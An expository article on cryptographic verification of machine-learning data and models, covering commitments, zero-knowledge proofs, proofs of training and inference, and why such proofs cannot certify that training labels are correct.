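# Verifying machine-learning data with cryptography when the correct function is unknown

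## Commitments, proofs and learning from examples

Cryptography lets two parties who do not trust each other check claims about data that one of them keeps secret. The owner first fixes the data with a commitment, then proves that a calculation on the data gave the stated result, without revealing the data. Researchers have applied these tools to machine learning for about a decade. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27 studies published between June 2017 and August 2025. The tools need a calculation that someone can write down, but people turn to machine learning when they cannot write down the calculation they care about. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in verifying machine-learning data.

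A hospital group might want software that finds fractures in X-rays. A seller offers a model, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, and says that it trained the model on 100,000 X-rays from other hospitals. The buyer cannot see those X-rays because of patient confidentiality. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar sale, in which a client hands a learning task to a company that claims to have plenty of good data the client cannot get.

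The buyer wants to know whether the seller trained the model in the way it claims, and on these X-rays instead of some cheaper collection. It also wants to know whether the X-rays come from real patients, and whether the ones marked "fracture" show a fracture. Most of all, it wants to know whether the model will work on its own patients. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others.

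### Commitments

A commitment is a short string that ties its sender to a piece of data without revealing the data. Halevi and Micali's *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* (1996) compares it to a locked box containing a message, which the sender hands over and later lets the receiver open. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), Balan, Learney and Wood say that such a scheme must be hiding, so that the commitment reveals nothing about its contents, and binding, so that the sender cannot open it to a different value.

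A common way to build one uses a hash function, a public procedure $H$ that turns data of any length into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits. Suppose the seller wants to commit to the label of a single X-ray. Publishing $H(\text{fracture})$ would not hide it, because the buyer can compute the hashes of "fracture" and "no fracture" and see which one matches. Lecture notes from Stanford and slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, both raise this problem for any message that is easy to guess. The remedy is to mix in a long random string $r$ and publish

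$$c = H(m, r),$$

where $m$ is the message. To open the commitment, the seller reveals $m$ and $r$, and the buyer recomputes the hash. Until then the buyer would have to guess $r$ as well as $m$, and if $r$ has 256 bits there are $2^{256}$ possibilities. The seller, for its part, could cheat only by finding a second pair $(m', r')$ with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision.

The seller can commit to a whole dataset with a single hash by building a Merkle tree. The seller commits to each X-ray together with its label, hashes the commitments in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. For 100,000 X-rays the tree has 17 levels of hashing, so the seller can later open one X-ray by revealing it, its label, its random string and about 17 other hashes, without revealing the other X-rays.

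Nobody has proved that collisions in SHA-256 are hard to find; the evidence is that people have tried hard to find them and failed. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, produced the first practical collisions for a version reduced to 35 steps, up from 31, which still leaves a wide margin. Less-studied functions can be broken quickly. In November 2026, an internal model of the Chinese AI company MiniMax found collisions in Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, two old candidates for a US hash standard, in under three seconds. A scheme can also be insecure even when the hard problem it relies on remains unbroken. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to examine published constructions and found a commitment scheme that doesn't bind the sender, because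 its commitments can be opened to any message.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes the data without revealing anything about them. To convince the buyer that the data have some property, the seller needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about them. The seller is the prover, the untrusted party who makes a claim, and the buyer is the verifier, who checks it.

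The statement to be proved must be exact. ZKProof, a community effort to standardise the field's terms and methods, builds it from a relation $R(x, w)$, a computable condition that the proof shows to hold between public values $x$ and hidden values $w$. One can think of $R$ as a program that reads $x$ and $w$ and either accepts or rejects, and the prover claims to know some $w$ that makes it accept. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example from digital signatures, which show that the holder of a particular key approved a particular piece of data. The statement is that a large number $N$ is a valid signing key. Here $x$ is $N$, and $w$ is a pair of secret primes whose product is $N$ and which meet some further conditions. Checking the product takes one multiplication, but finding the primes from $N$ alone is very hard.

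ZKProof requires three properties of a proof system. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a cheating prover cannot convince an honest verifier of a false statement, except with tiny probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the statement is true. Strictly, a proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers limited to efficient computation. ZKProof calls both "proofs", as does most writing on machine learning.

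Claus Schnorr's 1990 protocol lets someone prove knowledge of a secret in three messages without revealing any of it. The example here uses small numbers, with all arithmetic modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The secret is $w = 7$, and the public value is $x = 2^7 = 128$, which reduces to 13. The relation between them is $2^w = x$.

The prover picks a random number $k$, say 3, and sends $t = 2^3 = 8$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$ between 0 and 10, say 5. The prover then sends $s = k + cw = 38$, which it may reduce to 5 because the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps. The verifier checks that $2^s = t \cdot x^c$ modulo 23. Both sides equal 9, so the verifier accepts.

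An honest prover always passes, since $2^{k + cw}$ equals $2^k \cdot (2^w)^c$. If a prover could answer two different challenges $c$ and $c'$ for the same $t$, with responses $s$ and $s'$, they could compute $w$ as $(s - s')/(c - c')$ modulo 11. So someone who does not know $w$ can prepare for only one challenge in eleven. The numbers used in practice run to thousands of bits, which makes the chance of a lucky challenge negligible. The verifier learns nothing about $w$, because the random $k$ masks it. Anybody could make up a convincing record of the exchange by choosing $s$ and $c$ first and solving for $t$. The real exchange is convincing because the prover must send $t$ before seeing $c$.

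General-purpose systems do the same for any relation that a program of bounded length can check, usually by first translating the program into a long list of additions and multiplications. As Peng and colleagues note, checking the result usually takes far less computation than producing it. When the data is committed, the public $x$ includes the commitment, the hidden $w$ includes the data and the random string, and the program first recomputes the hash. *ZKBoost* (2026) combines commitments and proofs in this way to prove that a model results from running a stated training procedure on a hidden dataset, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) hides a language model's weights but makes public its architecture and the text used to evaluate it.

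An argument is only as sound as the hardness assumption it rests on. Many compact arguments rely on elliptic curves, a family of mathematical groups also used for signatures and encryption. After a week of public warnings, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) reported a consensus in early December that P-256, one of the standard curves, was "significantly less" secure than expected. Nobody had published an attack, and it was unclear whether the weakness extended to other curves. If the curve used in an argument were broken, a seller could prove false statements. Hash-based commitments do not depend on elliptic curves.

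### Learning from examples

The hospital wants a program that computes the unknown target function $f$, which gives the correct label for every input. Here an input is an X-ray $z$, and $f(z)$ is "fracture" or "no fracture". Radiologists approximate $f$ well, but they cannot state it as a rule about pixel brightness. In supervised learning, a developer instead collects labelled examples, which are inputs paired with labels that may be wrong. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights until its outputs mostly match those labels.

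The hypothesis class, written $\mathcal{H}$, is the set of functions that the procedure could output. For a neural network of fixed design, $\mathcal{H}$ contains one function for every setting of the weights. The target function may well lie outside $\mathcal{H}$, in which case even the best function in $\mathcal{H}$ makes some mistakes.

Agreement with the training examples is a poor measure of success. A program that stored all 100,000 X-rays and looked up the answers would make no mistakes on them and be useless for the next patient. What counts is performance on the population distribution $D$, the unknown probability distribution from which real cases come. Each case drawn from $D$ is a pair $(z, y)$ of an X-ray and its correct label. The loss of a model $h$ is the probability that its answer is wrong on a fresh case drawn from $D$:

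$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(z,y) \sim D}[h(z) \neq y].$$

Nobody can compute this number exactly because $D$ is unknown. One can only estimate it by drawing cases from $D$ and counting errors. Goldwasser and colleagues call a model $\varepsilon$-good if its loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest loss achievable in $\mathcal{H}$.

The number of examples a developer needs to find such a model depends on how rich the class is. Richness is usually measured by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. For example, a class of crude rules might label an X-ray "fracture" if the widest gap in the bone exceeds some threshold, with each rule using a different threshold. A single X-ray can get either label, depending on the threshold. But if two X-rays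 have gaps of 1 and 3 millimetres, no threshold labels the first a fracture and the second sound, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit can produce all four patterns on two X-rays. On three, they cannot label the smallest and largest gaps as fractures without also including the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

A classical theorem, which Goldwasser and colleagues restate, turns this into a number of examples. For a class of VC dimension $d$, finding an $\varepsilon$-good model with probability at least $1 - \delta$ takes a number of random examples proportional to

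$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Multiplying the dimension by ten requires roughly ten times as many examples, and halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many. The formula covers the worst possible $D$, so a particular problem may need fewer. The formula also assumes the examples come from $D$.

The seller's X-rays may well come from somewhere else. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are: it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Suppose that the buyer's and the seller's cases differ only in their mix of body parts:

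| | Hip | Wrist | Ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Seller | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The two distributions differ most on the event "the X-ray shows a hip", which has probability 0.5 under one and 0.2 under the other, so the distance is 0.3. Half the sum of the three differences gives the same result, (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3.

A model giving a wrong answer is also an event, so its loss can differ between the two distributions by at most 0.3. The difference can still be large. A model that errs on 20% of hips and 2% of everything else has a loss of 5.6% on the seller's cases, which the seller could honestly report, and 11% on the buyer's.

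### What a relation can express

Suppose the seller commits to the ages of its $n$ patients and claims that their average is 61. The public values are the commitment $c$, the number $n$ and the claimed average; the hidden values are the ages $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and the random string $r$. The program for $R$ checks that $H(m_1, \dots, m_n, r) = c$ and that the ages add up to $61n$. Both checks are ordinary arithmetic, so the seller can prove that 61 is the average of the committed ages without showing any of them.

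Now suppose that the seller commits to an X-ray $z$ with the label "fracture" and wants to prove that the X-ray shows a fracture. The program can recompute the hash as before, but it would also have to compare the label with $f(z)$, and nobody has a program for $f$, which is why the hospital wants a model. The seller could substitute a test that is computable, such as comparing the label with an existing model's output or checking that a radiologist signed it. Whichever test the seller chooses, the proof shows only that the label passes it. The label could still be wrong, because models and radiologists make mistakes.

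Work on verified computation takes the function as given. In *State of the Art Report*, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) explain that checking whether the prover carried out the stated computation is a different problem from deciding whether it was the right computation to ask for. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this point to the sale of a model, where a cryptographic protocol can assure the client that the company ran the promised training but cannot detect skewed or low-quality training data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that the committed dataset is authentic and excludes from its threat model a provider who forges or freely chooses the data.

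## Proving that a known computation was run on committed data

Nobody can write down the target function $f$, but the training procedure and the trained model are both ordinary programs, so a seller can prove that it ran either one correctly.

### One training step by hand

For example, a model with a single weight $\theta$ might read one number $z$ from an X-ray, such as the width of a gap in the bone, and predict a severity score $\theta z$, which should match a label $y$. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the prediction error, multiplies it by $z$, and subtracts a tenth of the result, rounded down, from the weight.

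Suppose the public starting weight is 20 and the seller's hidden example is $z = 2$, $y = 29$. The model predicts 40, which is 11 too high. Multiplying this error by $z$ gives 22, and a tenth of that rounds down to 2, so the new weight is $20 - 2 = 18$. The prediction falls to 36, which is closer to 29.

The seller first commits to $z$ and $y$, and to every intermediate number. The two sides then write the step as constraints, which are equations that use only addition and multiplication:

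$$
\begin{aligned}
p &= \theta z \\
e &= p - y \\
g &= e z \\
g &= 10s + t, \quad 0 \le t \le 9 \\
\theta' &= \theta - s
\end{aligned}
$$

The fourth line replaces the division. The seller supplies the quotient $s$ and the remainder $t$, and the constraint checks them by multiplying. Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number, and this example uses 101.

Now suppose the seller skips the step and claims a new weight of 14. The last line forces $s = 6$. To satisfy the fourth and third lines, the seller can set $g = 60$, $t = 0$ and $e = 30$. But the second line then fails, because $p - y = 40 - 29 = 11$, not 30. The seller can move the discrepancy to another line by changing other numbers, but can't eliminate it.

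A buyer who could see all the numbers would spot this at once. Since they are hidden, and a real model has billions of constraints, the buyer tests them all together. After the seller has committed, the buyer picks a random number $r$ and checks that

$$(\theta z - p) + r(p - y - e) + r^2(ez - g) + r^3(g - 10s - t) + r^4(\theta - s - \theta') = 0.$$

For an honest seller, every bracket is zero. For the cheating seller, the sum is $-19r$, which is zero modulo 101 only if $r = 0$. For any cheat, the sum is a polynomial in $r$ of degree at most four, so the cheat passes on at most four of the 101 possible challenges. Real systems use far larger sets of challenges. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, draws most of its challenges from a set of about $2^{124}$.

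To let the buyer check this sum without seeing the numbers in it, the seller encodes the committed values as a polynomial. For instance, the values 11 and 22 lie on the line $11 + 11x$, which gives 11 at $x = 0$ and 22 at $x = 1$. If the seller replaced 22 with 60, the line would become $11 + 49x$, which agrees with the original only at $x = 0$. Checking one random point will therefore almost always expose a change to the table. Many systems use polynomials in many variables with the sumcheck protocol. This protocol uses a series of short messages to reduce a claim about a sum over the whole table to a claim about one random point. The seller then proves that the value at that point is consistent with the commitment, without opening the rest.

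Even a single point reveals a little about the hidden values, so a zero-knowledge system masks it with random numbers. Sable doesn't mask it, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. The seller can avoid the back-and-forth by using the Fiat–Shamir transform, which computes $r$ as a hash of the seller's own commitments, so anyone can check the proof later.

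Working modulo 101 creates another loophole. Because 22 and 123 are equal modulo 101, the seller could set $s = 12$ and $t = 3$, since $10 \times 12 + 3 = 123$. The remainder is in its permitted range and all five equations hold, but the new weight is 8 instead of 18. A further range check, $0 \le s \le 9$, prevents this by keeping $10s + t$ below 101.

*ZKBoost* points to gaps of this kind in earlier proofs of training and inference. For the decision trees it studies, a prover could use overflow to reverse the result of a comparison and pass off a tree that the training algorithm would never have chosen. Solberg works modulo a prime just under $2^{31}$, and a single sum inside a language model can reach $2^{29}$, so he had to prove a bound on every intermediate value.

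### Relations for inference and training

Running a trained model on a new input is called inference. For a model $M$ with hidden weights, an X-ray $z$ and an answer $y$, the relation has public values $(c_M, z, y)$ and hidden values $(M, r)$, and it requires

$$c_M = H(M, r) \quad \text{and} \quad y = M(z).$$

If the patient's X-ray $z$ is also secret, the public values include a commitment to $z$ instead of $z$ itself. The first condition stops the seller from advertising one model and answering with a cheaper one.

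For training, write $S$ for the dataset. The public values are $(c_M, c_S, \text{seed})$, the hidden ones are $(M, S, r, r')$, and the relation requires

$$c_M = H(M, r), \quad c_S = H(S, r') \quad \text{and} \quad M = \mathrm{Train}(S, \text{seed}).$$

The seed is a number from which the program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. With the seed fixed, the program has one correct output.

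A seller who chooses the random seed for training gains some control over the model. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained 1,000 models on the same data with different seeds and compared them with a reference model. By picking among the seeds, a dishonest trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of the reference model's confident predictions, and all 1,000 models would have valid proofs of training. Letting the buyer help choose the seed prevents this, but a seller with many buyers would have to retrain for each. Deriving the seed from a hash of the data commitment doesn't help by itself, because the seller can keep changing the commitment's random string until the hash gives a seed they like.

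Tan and colleagues instead drop the training run from the statement and prove that the model is close to the best one for the committed data. Some training problems, including logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, have a single best set of weights $\theta^*$, at which the slope of the training loss is zero. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, makes the slope grow by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from $\theta^*$. Hence

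$$\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L_S(\theta) \rVert}{\lambda},$$

where $L_S$ is the loss on the training data, including the penalty, and $\nabla L_S$ is its slope. If the slope is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the weights are within 0.02 of the optimum. The prover computes one slope instead of replaying thousands of steps, which made the statement up to 246 times smaller when written in true-or-false operations, and up to 5 times smaller in additions and multiplications. Ordinary training of a large neural network has no such unique optimum, so the bound doesn't carry over to it.

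### What the proofs cost

The first practical experiments with proofs of training used logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights the input's features. An earlier attempt to use a general-purpose proof system on a linear model had run out of memory with 2,000 data points. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reported a proof of training on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The proof took over an hour, compared with about one second for the training.

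Later work proved the training of neural networks. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT*. At that rate, a thousand iterations would take more than ten days, and the fracture classifier would probably need many thousands. *zkLLMPoT* also cites a proof of privacy-preserving training that took on the order of 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images.

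*ZKBoost* avoids repeating the training. Its model is a set of decision trees, which sort records by yes-or-no questions. Each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Since the prover already has the finished trees, the proof only needs to show that every question was the best available at its point in the tree. The trees can be checked in parallel, although the training algorithm had to build them one after another. The prover and verifier have to exchange messages throughout, so the proof convinces only the verifier who takes part.

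Proving inference takes much less computation than proving training, because inference is one pass through the model. zkLLM (2024) proved answers from language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg's Sable (November 2026) proves inference through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open model, on one graphics processor.

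| Source of the figures | Computation proved | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training logistic regression on 262,144 records | 70 minutes, plus an untimed preparatory phase | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| *ZKBoost* | Training 100 decision trees on three datasets | 19 to 53 minutes on a fast local network | 52 to 154 GB exchanged | Runs alongside proving |
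| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | zkLLM on Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |

A token is a word or part of a word. Proving takes Sable about 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for the request in the table. Sable's proofs are large and not zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends them for auditors of open models.

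Anthropic's FlashProve, released the same month, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses 16 billion for each token. A proof is about 19 MB, and one processor handles about 111 tokens a second. By default, each proof covers only one output token, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

A fracture classifier is usually far smaller than any of these language models, so the hospital's seller could reasonably attach a proof to every diagnosis. Proving the classifier's whole training run would take much more work. None of these systems has proved the full training of a large language model.

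Sampling takes even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to every intermediate value of the computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then opens only the values along a path through the network. Verification takes 12 milliseconds. But the opened path exposes some of the weights, and the verifier can miss a fault elsewhere in the network.

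### The floating-point problem

The constraints above use whole numbers, but computers train and run most models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Each operation rounds its result, so the final result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which graphics processors add numbers depends on the software and on how many requests they handle at once, so the same model and input can give slightly different results. In a language model, a small difference can change one token and, as a result, all the text after it.

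One solution is to define the model in whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding, and run that version. *ZKBoost* does this for decision trees and stays within one percentage point of the usual accuracy. Solberg found a larger loss for Qwen2.5-32B. The whole-number model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so a buyer needs to see accuracy figures for that version too.

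*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the floating-point model unchanged. The provider records its computation, and the proof checks that the results of randomly chosen blocks are within a limit on rounding error. Every block starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. The guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every request and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the proving work. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, corrupt nearly every block and would be caught at the default settings.

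*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) goes further with a protocol in which the prover and verifier themselves compute approximately. Let $C(x)$ be the exact output of a computation $C$ on input $x$, without any rounding. For a claimed output $y$ and two limits $\Delta_0 < \Delta$, the verifier always accepts an honest prover if $|y - C(x)| \le \Delta_0$, and rejects any prover with high probability if $|y - C(x)| > \Delta$. It may do either for errors between the two limits.

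Allowing for rounding makes false claims harder to detect. In exact arithmetic, a false claim leaves a nonzero polynomial, such as $-19r$, which is rarely zero at a random point. A verifier that allows for rounding must also accept values close to zero, which are far more common, and a cheating prover could shrink its error a little in each round until it fell within the tolerance. Earlier in 2026, Bitan and colleagues showed how to control this for the sumcheck protocol alone. Das and colleagues extend the method to whole computations built from layers of additions and multiplications. They evaluate their polynomials only at complex numbers of absolute value 1, where they can bound the errors, and they set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every step.

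The result is theoretical so far. The precision sufficient for the proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and the steps of a neural network that are neither additions nor multiplications would need their own approximations. A proof with a tolerance also may not settle a yes-or-no answer. If the classifier reports a fracture whenever its score exceeds 0.5, a proof that the score is within 0.001 of 0.5004 doesn't establish whether it reports one.

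### Replaying parts of a training record

Because full proofs of training take so much computation, some researchers have settled for spot checks. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning. The trainer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of which examples it used in between. A verifier later reruns a few intervals, typically those in which the weights changed most, and checks that the results are close to the next saved weights, allowing for differences caused by floating-point rounding. The verifier also needs the training data, so the hospital would have to leave the check to an auditor whom the seller trusts with the X-rays.

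A forger can start from the weights it wants and invent training examples that would produce them. In the one-weight model, the false weight of 14 becomes correct if the seller says the label was 10 instead of 29. The error is then 30, the product is 60, and the weight falls by 6. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues did the equivalent for neural networks by slightly altering training inputs so that a rerun would lead from one made-up set of weights to the next, with less computation than honest training.

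The following year Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the scheme's inventors, published forgeries that required less computation and worked in more settings. The forgeries exploited the verifier's tolerance for rounding errors and its practice of checking only the largest updates. A forger can reach a stolen model through steps small enough to fall within the tolerance, and add a few large, correctly computed training steps for the verifier to check. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

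Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud replied in 2023 with proof of training data. The trainer must fix the order of the data and the source of randomness in advance, which leaves less room for invented examples. The method also uses memorisation. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the verifier can test whether each saved set of weights shows this effect on the data that supposedly came just before it. Their tests caught all the attacks then known against proof of learning. But the method relies on how models tend to behave, and a new forgery might imitate that behaviour.

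### Benchmark scores

A model's score on a fixed test is another known function. For a public test set $T$ of $n$ labelled examples, the seller can prove that its committed model gives the listed answer on exactly $k$ of them:

$$c_M = H(M, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\{(z, y) \in T : M(z) = y\}\right| = k.$$

In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues built such attestations with zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without talking to the prover. The proofs cover each inference on the test set, and the commitment shows that the same hidden weights produced all the answers. If the seller later provides inference proofs under the same commitment, the hospital also knows that it is using the model that was tested.

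A trainer who knows the test in advance can train the model on it, so *zkLLMPoT* requires the trainer to commit to the weights before the auditor reveals the test material. The auditor can choose what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a text or how its errors differ between two groups of people. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and passages of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds, and for a model with 13 billion it took 131 seconds. These figures are sums of separate measurements of the operations, so a complete proof could take longer. Proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, because the proof doesn't cover the training run.

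### What the verifier knows after accepting

Suppose the hospital accepts a proof of training, and later a proof of inference for one of its own X-rays. If the hash function and the proof system are secure, the hospital knows that the seller has a dataset and weights that match the published commitments. It also knows that the stated training program, run with the stated seed and rounding rules, turns that dataset into those weights, and that those weights give the stated answer on this X-ray. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call this assurance computational integrity.

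The hospital doesn't know how many other models the seller trained and discarded before choosing this one, or whether the labels are right. In the one-weight example, a seller who commits to a label of 29 can produce a valid proof that the new weight is 18, and a seller who commits to a label of 10 for the same X-ray can produce a valid proof that it is 14.

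## Why such a proof cannot show that the data are true

A proof of training works just as well with false labels, because its relation does not include the correct ones. To prove that the labels are right, the seller would need a different relation, and a short argument suggests that nobody can write it:

1. Every proof needs a relation that a program can check.
2. The label $y$ on an X-ray $z$ is correct if $y = f(z)$, where $f$ is the target function.
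3. Nobody has a program that computes $f$, or the hospital would not need a model.
4. Therefore nobody can write a program that checks whether $y = f(z)$.

The seller could try to avoid the problem by making the function one of the hidden values and proving that it knows some function $g$ with $g(z_i) = y_i$ for every example. But a table that lists each X-ray with its label is such a function even if the labels are wrong, so the proof would show only that no X-ray appears twice with different labels. Requiring $g$ to be a short program would rule out the table and force the labels to follow some simple pattern, but the pattern could still be wrong, such as marking every left wrist as fractured.

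Goldwasser and colleagues warn about skewed training data, and they also point out that even flawless data and execution do not guarantee a good model. The one-weight model from the previous section is an extreme case. It multiplies the width of a gap in the bone by a weight, so a hairline fracture with no measurable gap scores zero whatever the weight is. A seller could train this model on 100,000 perfectly labelled X-rays and prove every step, and the model would still be useless for hairline fractures.

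### Two worlds with the same messages

The following argument shows that no protocol can do without the missing relation as long as the hospital learns about $f$ only from the seller.

Children's bones have growth plates, strips of cartilage that appear on an X-ray as dark lines and can look like fractures. Suppose 1% of the hospital's X-rays show a faint dark line near the end of a bone, and the seller's dataset labels each of these X-rays "fracture". The lines could all be fractures, which would make the labels true, or all be growth plates, which would make them false. The images, the labels and the trained weights would be the same in both cases.

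In world A, the seller is honest and follows the protocol. In world B, the seller has the same dataset and can run the same program, so it can send the same messages. The hospital's decision depends on those messages and on its own random choices, neither of which differs between the worlds. Hence

$$\Pr_A[\text{accept}] = \Pr_B[\text{accept}].$$

A useful protocol would accept with a probability of, for example, at least 95% in world A and at most 5% in world B. No protocol can do both. At best, it is wrong half the time in each world, which is the same error rate the hospital would get by tossing a coin.

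The argument holds for any amount of computing power, so a faster computer or a stronger proof system would not change the result. Even if the seller revealed all 100,000 X-rays, a verifier that was only a program would receive the same images with the same labels in both worlds. Showing the images to a radiologist would help, but only because the radiologist knows something about $f$ that did not come from the seller.

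The argument does not apply to claims about a known function of the committed data. For example, whether the committed ages average 61 depends only on those ages, so the answer is the same in any two worlds with the same committed ages. The argument does apply to labels, because whether a label is true depends on a patient's bone, which is not part of the commitment.

The two worlds could also have the same $f$ but different population distributions $D$. The seller's mix of hips, wrists and ankles might match that of the hospital's patients in one world and not in the other, and the messages would again be the same. Herman and Rothblum (2025) likewise say in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* that a claim about an unknown distribution cannot be verified without any access to it.

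### How many trusted samples separate the worlds

Now give the hospital $m$ trusted samples, which are X-rays drawn at random from its own patients, with correct labels. Suppose that the two worlds disagree on a share $e$ of cases. Each sample misses the disagreement with probability $1 - e$, so the hospital sees at least one case on which the worlds differ with probability

$$1 - (1 - e)^m.$$

For the growth plates, $e$ is 1%. The probability is about 39% with 50 samples and just over 95% with 299, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. A 95% chance requires $m$ to be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - e)$, which is roughly $3/e$.

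| Share of cases on which the worlds differ | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A better statistical method would not reduce these numbers. If none of the samples shows a dark line, the hospital has seen the same things in both worlds, so the earlier argument applies. The acceptance probabilities in the two worlds therefore differ by at most $1 - (1 - e)^m$.

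The size of the seller's dataset does not appear in the formula, so 299 samples are as informative about a dataset of 100 million X-rays as about one of 100,000. The number of samples needed depends on how often the disputed cases occur among the hospital's own patients. A children's hospital might see the dark lines in 10% of its X-rays and need only 29 samples. False labels on kinds of X-ray that the hospital never takes will not show up in its samples, although they may still have affected the model's weights.

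The samples also need to be trustworthy. If the hospital's radiologists mistake growth plates for fractures too, their labels will be the same in both worlds, and no number of samples will distinguish the two. The hospital should hide the samples from the seller until the seller has committed to its data and model, or the seller could correct just those cases.

The hospital needs at least 299 samples even in an easy version of the problem, where it knows exactly what each world predicts. In practice it would compare the samples with the model's answers, and even an honest seller's model makes mistakes. The hospital would then have to tell two error rates apart, and distinguishing 5% from 6% takes thousands of samples.

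*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) proves a similar limit for choosing the better of two models. Suppose a buyer wants a model whose loss is within $\eta$ of the better one's, and sees the target function only through random labelled samples. The buyer then needs at least about $1/\eta$ samples, or about 100 for $\eta = 1\%$, even if the buyer can question two competing provers and one of them is honest.

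### Choosing a false input in secure computation

Secure multi-party computation, another branch of cryptography, has the same limit. It lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. Suppose three hospitals want to know the average number of fractures they missed last year, but none will reveal its own number. The true numbers are 12, 15 and 18, so the average is 15. If the third hospital enters 3 instead of 18, the protocol still runs correctly and gives an average of 10.

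The definition of security permits false inputs. Cryptographers compare the real protocol with an ideal one in which everyone hands their input to a trusted party, who calculates and returns the result. A protocol is secure if anything a cheater can achieve in the real version could also be achieved in the ideal one. But a cheater can lie to a trusted party too, so Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, calls the replacement of inputs unavoidable. Security does ensure that the third hospital chooses its false number without knowing the other two, so it can't work out what to enter to produce a particular average.

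*Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2009) describes a stronger ideal, in which the trusted party obtains all the participants' data and takes the correct inputs from it. If the calculation needs a bank balance, the trusted party uses the actual balance, so nobody can lie about it. No exchange of messages among the hospitals could achieve this, because a hospital that missed 18 fractures but claims 3 can send the same messages as one that missed 3.

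Goldreich allows one exception. If the other parties can verify an input, a protocol can force each party to use its correct input or stay out. For example, the hospitals might accept only numbers that an outside inspector has signed, though this works only if the inspector is right.

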